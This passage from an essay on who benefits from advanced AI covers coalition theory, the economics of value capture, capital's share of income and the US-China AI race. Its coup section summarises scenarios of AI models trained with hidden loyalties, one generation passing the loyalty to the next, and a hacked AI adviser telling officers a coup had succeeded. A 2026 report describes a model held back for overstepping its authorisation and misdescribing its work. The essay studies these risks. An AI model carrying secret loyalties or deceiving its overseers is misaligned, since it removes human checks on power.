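| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | Cash |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Either |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Services |

A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters pays them in cash, and everybody else gets nothing. The country loses $3 billion of value, but the supporters have no reason to complain. A ruler who needs a million supporters, even one who is no kinder, has to provide the services because a rival who promised them would beat an offer of $1,000 in cash.

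A small coalition also costs less to keep loyal. Suppose any 1,000 of the country's 1.5 million adults are enough to keep a ruler in power. A supporter who helps a challenger may be left out of the next coalition. If the challenger chose at random, the supporter's chance of a place would be one in 1,500, compared with two in three if a ruler needed a million supporters. Supporters who fear losing their place will stay loyal for less, and the ruler can keep the rest.

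Real governments mix the two kinds of reward, and even a dictator with few supporters may build schools if educated workers pay more tax. Critics also say that coalition size is hard to measure or to separate from democracy in general, so the evidence for the theory is less clear-cut than its arithmetic. The theory still explains OpenAI's crisis rather well, because Altman's winning coalition turned out to consist of staff and investors and didn't include the directors. In a general shareholder vote at Anthropic, the coalition could be as small as four people if a simple majority of the founders decides how to cast their block of votes.

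### When machines replace supporters

Rulers depend on the work of people who can refuse to do it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, and workers can strike. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. The vote would have been much harder to hold if the soldiers had obeyed every order.

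If obedient machines replaced most of these people, the ruler in the example might need only ten supporters, perhaps the commanders and engineers who look after the machines. Each could get $100 million. But the ruler would depend on each of them, and any of them could change sides, so the ruler would want to replace them too. An engineer who helps replace the soldiers can't count on the reward, because the ruler may soon be able to replace the engineers. This gives insiders a good reason to refuse to help, if they realise what they are building.

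Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state. It concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

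Open loyalty could result from fairly ordinary decisions. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. In a less extreme scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that ethical limits would hurt productivity. The system would then help the chief executive do things that are wrong but not yet illegal, such as training a hidden loyalty into the next model.

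At present, it would be very hard to make a prominent model secretly loyal to someone, because the work takes many skilled people and some of them would probably talk. A chief executive whose AI systems did the research wouldn't need those people. He could tell one generation of models to make the next secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until an army bought a model that had it. At Anthropic, AI already leads about a quarter of the research, though people supervise it. Auditors already struggle to find loyalties that researchers have hidden in small models.

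Exclusive access to the best models could develop even if nobody wanted it. Fewer companies can afford a leading model as costs rise, and the first to automate its research might leave the others behind. Inside that company, people whose research has been automated no longer need access to the best models. Security measures can make this worse. Keeping a model that can design weapons away from the public is sensible, but restrictions that exempt the chief executive leave that person with abilities nobody else can match or even examine.

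The report combines all three factors in a story set in 2030. The American government merges its AI development into one project under a Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside body has the skill to detect this. The army deploys drones and tanks that his systems designed. When the president moves towards war, Reeves, who has believed throughout that he is the responsible one, has robots surround the White House.

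In another of the report's scenarios, which doesn't involve robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell the others that a coup has already succeeded with broad support. Coups have often worked by creating that impression, and officers who all consult the same system would have few ways to check the claim.

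### What could stop an AI-enabled coup?

Rival systems are probably the best protection at present. If several groups have equally capable AI, none of them has the advantage that Reeves had, and a government can have one company's model inspect another's. The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had other suppliers. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink, so it advises governments not to merge them into a national project unless other dangers require it. But it concedes that a single project might be easier to protect from theft and under less pressure to cut corners on safety.

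A ruler also needs physical force, which software alone can't provide. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces didn't intervene, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Automating only part of an army could therefore be dangerous, particularly if a single flaw let someone take over many of the machines at once. The report's least convincing scenario is that a company secretly builds its own army of drones. Factories need land, materials and electricity, and a suspicious government could cut off the electricity long before the drones were ready.

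Court rulings and election results depend on people to carry them out. Judge Lin stopped much of the government's action against Anthropic within a month, and officials then had to obey her. If AI systems had been doing the officials' work and had put the president's orders ahead of hers, her ruling might have changed nothing. Elections could even help a would-be dictator at first. In one scenario, a head of state wins elections by landslides because he alone has a superhuman AI political adviser, and he dissolves the legislature only when few checks on his power remain. Courts and legislatures can do the most good by deciding whom government AI systems must obey while people still do most of the enforcing.

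Governments and armies may also adopt AI slowly, which would give them time to write such rules. Until an army has autonomous weapons, there is no risk of those weapons being disloyal. Slow adoption does less to limit the advantage a developer gets from exclusive access, because that advantage grows if its internal models improve quickly while everybody else uses old ones.

Most of the safeguards in the report would make leaders depend on other people again. A large group of autonomous weapons could require approval from several officials before it acted, and an army could buy its systems from several suppliers. AI developers could give different teams control of different stages of training, so that no single person could give a model a hidden loyalty. They could also record how staff and executives use the best models, let outside auditors see the training data and code, and train models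 to refuse to help with a coup. For dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, the report recommends access for a few vetted bodies, such as auditors and legislators from all the main parties. This would avoid helping terrorists through open access without giving one person sole use of those abilities.

A leader could abolish many of these safeguards, but the report argues that removing some, such as contract terms and legislative oversight, requires other people's consent. It also argues that many leaders who would seize power if given an easy chance wouldn't spend years creating one. This second argument is a guess about character, but it seems reasonable, and even an imperfect safeguard would stop the opportunists. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support such rules while nobody knows who would end up in control.

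Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so estimates of the danger rest on judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Power centralisation came fourth for severity over the next five years, averaging 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

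The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The survey's definition of the risk covers any concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits, so these figures don't measure the chance of a coup. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something like the collapse of democracy, and the financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated forecasts. Still, people who study AI risks evidently don't regard concentrated power as a fringe concern.

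### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that leaders could neglect their people without staging a coup. The name refers to the oil curse, in which a government that lives on oil money can ignore its citizens more safely than one that lives on their taxes. Governments and companies currently have selfish reasons to want people healthy and educated, because people do the work. Drago and Laine expect these reasons to weaken as AI takes over the work, starting with junior jobs and moving up. Similarly, Forethought argues that states might tax a few AI projects instead of millions of citizens and then find it easier to ignore what the citizens want.

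The evidence for the oil curse is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared more than a hundred states and found that those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But a badly run country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed, so such comparisons can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the curse had become visible only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the money.

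If Ross and Andersen are right, much depends on who controls the income. What a country is like before the income arrives also seems to matter. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Today's democracies would likewise have courts, parties and a free press in place before the AI boom, which is a reason to doubt that they would end up like the worst oil states.

AI could make the resource curse stronger or weaker than oil does. Oil money can pay for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so even the richest oil monarch has to keep some people happy. A ruler with enough capable AI might not have to, because AI could do those people's work. But citizens can also use AI, unlike oil, to study a budget, organise a campaign or challenge an official, so the curse should be weaker where ordinary people have good AI systems of their own.

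The residents would not necessarily be poor. If AI raised the invented country's budget from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the clinics, schools and clean water would cost a thousandth of it. Even a ruler with very little sympathy for the residents might pay for these services. The residents could live better than they do now, but they would have no way to make the ruler keep paying.

### When an institution serves none of its people

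In the coup scenarios and under the intelligence curse, somebody at the top still benefits, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that eventually perhaps nobody would. Chin and colleagues summarise its argument that the economy, the state and culture could each drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, without any machine rebelling. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar argument that power is widely spread today because economies, states and cultures need people's work, thought and consent.

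A bank might, for example, let an AI system approve loans because the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and other banks might do the same. Some years later, the system also proposes the bank's strategy. A chief executive who overrules it usually loses money, so the shareholders replace her with someone who overrules it less. The shareholders have handed their own decisions to AI fund managers for the same reasons. Everyone has acted sensibly at each step, but the bank now pursues growth in ways that nobody there chose or could easily change.

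People with obedient AI systems could ask them for a warning, but that might not be enough for them to change course, because a bank that went back to human judgement would lose business to banks that didn't. Banks would have to agree to stop together, or a government would have to make them. Governments have solved similar problems before, for example by limiting working hours, but they did so partly because they needed the workers' votes and labour. The argument is therefore most worrying if the intelligence curse is also real.

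Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, so that governments can limit AI's influence before it is too late. Measuring this will be difficult because a board that approves nearly everything its AI system proposes may have lost control of the company or may just have a very good adviser, and the minutes of its meetings would look the same in either case.

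## How much of the gain does the owner keep?

A company's AI system could obey the company and no one else, and work for the whole company, yet the company could still keep little of the value. Most of an invention's value usually goes to the people who buy or copy it. The strong form of the claim about builders holds only if they keep most of the value of AI.

### Consumer surplus and monopoly profit

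Suppose an AI system can check a contract using $5 of computing power, and ten customers each need one contract checked. The first would pay up to $100, the second up to $90, and so on down to the tenth, who would pay up to $10. If several companies own equally good systems, they undercut one another until the price is close to $5. The customers then get about $500 of consumer surplus in total, and the sellers earn only enough to stay in business.

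A company with the only such system would charge more. Its most profitable single price is $60, at which five customers buy and the company makes a monopoly profit of $275. The other five go without, although each would have paid more than the check costs to provide, so $125 of value is lost. If the company could charge each customer the most they would pay, it would serve all ten and keep the entire gain.

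| Seller | Price | Customers served | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several equal rivals | $5 | 10 | $0 | $500 |
| Monopolist with one price | $60 | 5 | $275 | $100 |
| Monopolist with personal prices | $10 to $100 | 10 | $500 | $0 |

An owner can therefore keep all or none of the gain from the same system, depending on who else has one and how finely the owner can vary prices between customers. AI developers already charge some customers by use, some by subscription and the largest by negotiated contract.

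### From 2% to 40%

If a system creates value V after costs and its owner captures a share s of it, the owner gets sV and everyone else gets (1 − s)V.

The best-known estimate of s for past technology comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he looked for profits from innovation above the normal return on investment in the American economy from 1948 to 2001, and concluded that producers had kept about 2% of the value. In a 2004 version of the work, he explained that their share started low, at around 7%, and then shrank by about a fifth each year as others caught up. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would lose profits in the same way, because gold would get cheap once other people learned how to make it.

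If an AI system creates $1 trillion of value a year, a 2% share gives its owner $20 billion and everyone else $980 billion. A hypothetical 40% share gives the owner $400 billion and everyone else $600 billion. Most of the value still goes to outsiders, but the owner would make a larger annual profit than any company ever has.

Nordhaus's 2% is an average over half a century of inventions, many of them easy to copy, and some innovators kept a far larger share. A leading AI model costs billions to train, which keeps most would-be copiers out. But several companies can afford it, and they sell fairly similar products.

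The (1 − s)V that goes to outsiders is also a net figure, so some outsiders can lose even when the group gains. If AI saves a law firm's clients $10 million and cuts the wages of the firm's junior staff by $3 million, outsiders as a group gain $7 million.

### Selling the system's work or keeping it

An owner can influence s by choosing whether to rent the system to anyone who pays or keep it and use it to trade stocks, design drugs or write software under its own name. Renting it out usually makes V larger, because customers find uses that the owner would never have thought of, but it leaves the owner with a smaller share of V than keeping the system would.

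The most profitable choice for the owner can leave everyone else with far less. Suppose that selling the system creates $1 trillion of value and the owner gets 2% of it, while keeping the system creates only $60 billion and the owner gets 40%. The owner earns $20 billion by selling and $24 billion by keeping. Everyone else gets $980 billion if the owner sells and $36 billion if it doesn't. With these shares, an owner who cares only about profit would keep the system even if doing so created almost 95% less value than selling.

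In practice, a company would find it hard to get 40% of anything by keeping an AI system to itself. To take the profits of the drug industry, it would need laboratories, trial results, factories and the trust of regulators, and it would need similar things for banking and law. It would also gain little from keeping the system if a rival sold one that was nearly as good to the companies it hoped to beat. The economist Justin Wolfers thinks this kind of competition matters most. Aussienomics' *the most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* quotes his warning that without it, "one LLM will come to own close to all of GDP", which he admits mildly overstates the case. The blog objects that running a model isn't free, that AI mostly helps workers rather than replacing them, and that even a dominant firm such as Google has to serve its users well while they can leave, though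 this last objection holds only if they have a rival to switch to.

An AI seller with no close rival can take much of an industry's profit without entering it. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an economy that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge firms a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee to use the system at all. The usage fee raises prices for the firms' customers, and the access fee reduces the number of firms because each has to sell enough to cover it.

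As an invented example, suppose each firm in an industry has fixed costs of $2 million and keeps a fifth of its sales after running costs. Each firm then needs sales of $10 million to break even, and an industry with $1 billion of sales has room for 100 firms. An access fee of $2 million doubles the fixed costs, leaving room for only 50. Customers have fewer products to choose from, and the fees leave the country. If the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton think a government would have to regulate both.

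The monopolist can charge only so much for usage before firms go back to employing people. That limit depends on what the displaced workers can earn elsewhere. If they crowd into other jobs and wages there fall, they become cheaper to rehire, which holds down the fee. In a simpler version of the model, some workers can lose first when AI gets cheap enough to replace them and again if the monopolist raises its price, because the industry then shrinks and needs even fewer of them. This is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about any real country. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI profits never come back into the local economy, which is a reasonable approximation for most countries but a poor one for the United States.

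### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, AI developers held back models or released them only to chosen customers, but mostly for reasons other than profit. In June, OpenAI gave an early version of GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, 2026). In late September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. OpenAI was unhappy with how well the model kept to what it was authorised to do and how it described its work to users (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November.

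When companies chose which customers could use a model, the usual reason was its hacking ability. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected security experts and planned to extend access to partners in its Fairwind programme, which has 650. It then opened the model to subscribers to its most expensive plan and to paying software developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

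Anthropic's case is the most useful for judging motives. In November it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology and is sold mainly to organisations Anthropic has verified. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same price for both. If Anthropic were restricting Mythos to profit from scarcity, it would presumably charge more for it.

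When Anthropic or Google restricts access to a model for safety, the restriction can still be worth money to those who have access. A bank approved to use a security model can find flaws in its own systems before a rival without one does. The developer also gets to use everything first, and Anthropic and OpenAI first use their models to build the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company published before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI. Anthropic says in the document that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

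AI research is the one industry where a developer already has the staff, computers and customers it needs, so keeping a model to use there is far easier than keeping one to become a drug company. The developer can also sell its current model while keeping an unreleased one, and spend the revenue on chips that the unreleased model runs on as it helps design the next.

So far no developer has stayed ahead for long. In November, Fable 5.2 replaced Carbon at the top of a widely used index of model ability within days of Carbon's release. As long as the lead changes this often, a developer that stopped selling would lose its revenue and gain only a few weeks' advantage. Models that anyone can download lag behind the leaders, but they also limit what developers can charge for older abilities.

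### What customers pay

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous model. Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, which does repetitive tasks while a larger model plans the work.

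Customers care more about the price of a finished job, which may not fall when tokens get cheaper. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Fable 5.2 has no setting that turns this off. If an old model needed 30,000 output tokens for a job at the old price, the output cost $1.50. A new model that needs 50,000 tokens at the lower price costs $2. But if the old model failed half the time and the new one rarely does, the new one still costs less per finished job. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, which at least shows that the two companies compete on price per job as well as price per token.

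Some prices are also introductory offers. Google listed Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, and at twice that afterwards. If a developer drove out its rivals, customers would find out how much competition had been keeping the price down.

### What developers earn

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its share sale, and nearly all its business is AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have published accounts for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, which makes it hard to tell how much their AI models bring in. OpenAI has put off its listing until next year, so estimates of its revenue still depend on what it and its investors choose to reveal.

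*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but about $72.4 billion of that loss isn't money Anthropic spent. The company had promised some investors shares in the future, and the recorded cost of that promise rose as the company became more valuable. The operating loss for the six months was $693 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, according to *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026), so it kept about $8 of every $100 that customers paid, before interest and tax.

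Most of the rest went to other companies. Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half, 55% of its revenue, and it has committed to spending far more. Estimates of that commitment vary with what they include. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion in the headline, Kahawatungu adds up the contracts with named suppliers to about $637 billion, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. These are promises to pay over many years, but they make cloud companies and chip makers large beneficiaries of Claude whether or not Anthropic's shareholders ever do well.

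A profit of $8 in every $100 doesn't measure s, because it compares profit with what customers pay rather than with what Claude is worth to them. It is also low partly because Anthropic spends so much on training its next models, which might pay off later. Investors evidently expect it to. Before the share sale, some valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). To justify $1.5 trillion, Anthropic might need a profit of about $60 billion a year. If it kept Nordhaus's 2% of the value it created, it would have to create $3 trillion of value a year to earn that, about a tenth of what the American economy produces. If it kept 40%, it would need to create $150 billion. Buyers of the shares are therefore betting either that AI will be enormously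 valuable or that Anthropic will keep much more of the value than innovators usually have.

### What users, firms and young workers get

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and only a small fraction of them had a subscription. Revenue doesn't measure what free users gain, so the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. From this they estimated a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024, many times what developers earned from American users that year.

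Answers to such questions are rough because few people have practice putting a price on a chatbot. The question is also about giving up every chatbot at once. Someone who wants $98 to do without all of them might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini for $5, and $5 is closer to what OpenAI could charge that person before they left. That difference is the main reason to think s is low now.

Businesses pay more readily. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were among these customers. These figures measure only spending, and firms sometimes spend a lot on things that turn out not to work.

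There is less evidence that the spending raises profits. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. AI could be producing larger gains than this suggests, because competition can pass them on to customers. If every accountancy firm in a city halves the time it takes to prepare a tax return, competition will push down the fee, and none of them will report a higher profit. The gain will go to people filing tax returns, whom the survey doesn't cover.

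Young workers are the most likely to lose out first, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it is ready to dismiss anyone. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to older workers in the same jobs. The comparison can't rule out every other cause, such as firms having hired too many beginners a few years earlier. For the economy as a whole, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence on whether AI has yet displaced workers as mixed.

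Even a clear loss of jobs wouldn't show who had gained from it. Suppose a design studio spends $10,000 on AI instead of hiring a beginner at $60,000. The developer and its suppliers get the $10,000. The studio keeps the other $50,000 until its competitors make the same switch, and after that its clients get it through lower fees, but the beginner goes without the job in both cases.

### If machines replace labour

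All of this evidence comes from a period in which AI still needs people. In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel ask who will receive the income once AI no longer needs people. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

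Trammell and Patel think he was wrong because capital has needed labour. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and computers. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so when the rich pile up capital, each piece earns less and workers become more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots can use the hammers, though, extra capital keeps its value, and Trammell and Patel expect its owners' share of income to rise towards 100%.

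The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. More capital per worker therefore raises this ratio when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1.

Suppose capital begins with a third of all income, and capital per worker doubles. Capital's share falls to 20% if σ is 0.5 and rises to 41% if σ is 2. If σ is 2 and capital per worker grows a thousandfold, the share reaches 94%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States, so their forecast requires AI to change a long-stable relationship between the two. They think it will, because a machine that can do all the work a person can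 is, by definition, highly substitutable for labour.

In the thousandfold example, output per worker grows about 126-fold and wages about 11-fold. Workers get a tiny share of the output but are still much richer than before. Nordhaus made this point in 2021, writing that "Capital eventually gets virtually all the cake" but that labour's crumbs would keep growing at a phenomenal rate. Athey and Scott Morton quote him and ask whether workers would benefit from the crumbs if a monopolist kept the things that machines make expensive. Wages could also fall if machines did every job better and for less than a person needs to live on. The example rules this out by assuming that some labour is still needed.

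### Would the share really reach 100%?

Capital's share of income can rise much more easily than it can reach 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI might push σ above 1 but says Trammell and Patel then skip to the extreme case in which capital gets everything. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task at which people have an advantage, or if capital grows forever and faster than the workforce.

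Capital can grow forever only if savers always find it worthwhile to add more. Albrecht supposes that they want a return of 3% a year for waiting, and that AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. A new machine must then produce 33% of its cost every year, no matter how many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, because land runs short or people lose interest in additional chips, capital stops growing, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

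Whether machines can return more than 33% a year depends on how fast they can copy themselves. A robot factory that builds a copy of itself in a year easily exceeds that rate, but one that takes five years falls short. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. Obsolescence is also a weaker objection than Albrecht suggests, because last year's chip loses value when the same money buys a better one. Investors who replace their chips can therefore own ever more computing power without saving any more. Albrecht is right that nobody has shown the return would stay high forever. But an economy in which 80% of income went to capital would still be very different from any that has existed, and the remaining 20% would matter to most workers mainly because it was their income.

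Automation could also stall for lack of money. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that part of the saving that pays for machines comes from wages, which the machines may reduce. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough on its own to pay for further automation.

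In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation that makes the economy slightly poorer can still make it easier to pay for more automation. In an invented economy with an income of $100 billion, further automation costs $15 billion a year. The owners of the machines earn $40 billion and save 30% of it, or $12 billion, so workers must save the other $3 billion. If the owners' income rises to $55 billion, they save $16.5 billion and no longer need the workers' money. This could happen even if total income fell to $95 billion, as long as the owners received $55 billion of it.

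People can still earn wages after breakaway. In the model, adding machines raises labour income when people and machines are poor substitutes and lowers it when they are close substitutes. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs remain, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average wage statistics would then look healthy because they leave out people who no longer earn a wage.

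### Owners of capital and builders of AI

Even if Trammell and Patel are entirely right, the income goes to owners of capital in general, and the builder of the AI system is only one of them. If several AI developers competed, they would earn an ordinary return on their investment, as would the owners of robot factories, power stations and mines. A single developer that everyone depended on could also take much of the other owners' income through fees. High returns on capital come from machines that can replace workers, and monopoly profit comes from a lack of rivals, so an economy could have either without the other.

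Statistics on capital's share of income combine returns from productive machinery with income from housing and from markups, the amount by which firms price above cost. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured rise in the share came from housing and markups rather than machinery. If the share rises over the next ten years, it will take some care to work out whether automation, housing or markups are responsible.

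Competition doesn't help people who have nothing to sell. The investor Garry Tan replied to Trammell and Patel that open markets do more good than redistribution. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a survey of the replies, answers that falling prices don't help someone with no income. He thinks a very small tax could support such people in a world that rich, provided that a government could still collect it. His larger objection is that the whole discussion rests on the assumption that people will keep owning the capital. If AI systems can hold property and invest better than people do, they might end up with most of it, and a system powerful enough to ignore its owner has no particular reason to respect people's ownership rights.

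If property survives, the outcome depends heavily on who owns it when the change comes. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots. Shares in companies are far more concentrated than wealth as a whole, and shares in young private companies are even more concentrated. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

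Since November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy a stake in Anthropic, which slightly weakens the complaint that ordinary savers can't invest in AI companies. But private investors had already valued the company at $965 billion in May, so the gains until then went to its founders, its staff and the investors allowed in earlier.

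## Does it matter which country controls the leading system?

Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and everyone else has to accept whatever these two countries do. For example, the American government can decide where Anthropic's chips and models may go, and a foreigner who buys a share of the company doesn't get a vote in American elections.

Which country leads could matter a great deal if the others could no longer catch up and the leader could give them orders. If the lead stayed small, the effects would be more ordinary, and other countries would mostly care about who could use good AI and on what terms.

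### How a lead could become permanent

Some writers on AI think that the first state with a superintelligence could dominate the world for good. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this claim seriously but doubt that trying to get there first is wise. The claim usually starts from AI that improves AI. Suppose one country is seven months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every four months, the leader's system is about 3.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same seven months make it 128 times as capable. (Nobody has a scale on which "twice as capable" means anything exact, so the numbers only show how a short lead could become a large one.)

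Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when it defeated Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that a superintelligence might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence, and the rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it. The leader could maintain its dominance by forbidding anyone else to build a competing system.

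This would require a large lead that stays secret. An AI model is a file, so a spy who copied it would immediately give their country the leader's system, if the country had enough computers to run it. Rivals can also learn a good deal by training their own models on a better model's answers.

The leader must then turn its AI into power before the others catch up. A brilliant design for a missile defence still needs factories, test launches and years of construction, unless robots can do the work much faster. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against some countermeasures. For instance, a country worried about its missile launchers could build many fake ones.

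Finally, a country can gain a monopoly on powerful AI only if its rivals don't stop it. States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to overtake them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers would sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly, and that the fear of sabotage might deter them all from trying. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

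The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, helped by spies inside the American project. For much of that time the United States had few bombs, and it never used them to stop the Soviet programme. Someone who believes a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance can fairly reply that an AI system, unlike a bomb, might help design a better one. Still, the United States failed to keep its bomb designs secret or turn a four-year lead into lasting power, and the present lead in AI is a good deal shorter.

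### Months or years?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models lagged the best model overall by about three months on average. The two figures can differ, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, because American companies have also published strong ones and Epoch averaged over different sets of models. The UK's AI Security Institute cited estimates of four to eight months for open-weight models in December 2025.

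These estimates could make the followers look closer than they are. They come mostly from tests, and a developer can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at long and messy work. They also leave out the unreleased models that American companies use internally. The estimates are about a year old. The gap in a single subject, such as hacking, may also be very different from the gap measured across many subjects.

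China is further behind in chips than in models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, though he has an interest in saying so. But he also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy with an American licence, which suggests Beijing is willing to accept worse chips for now to build up its own suppliers.

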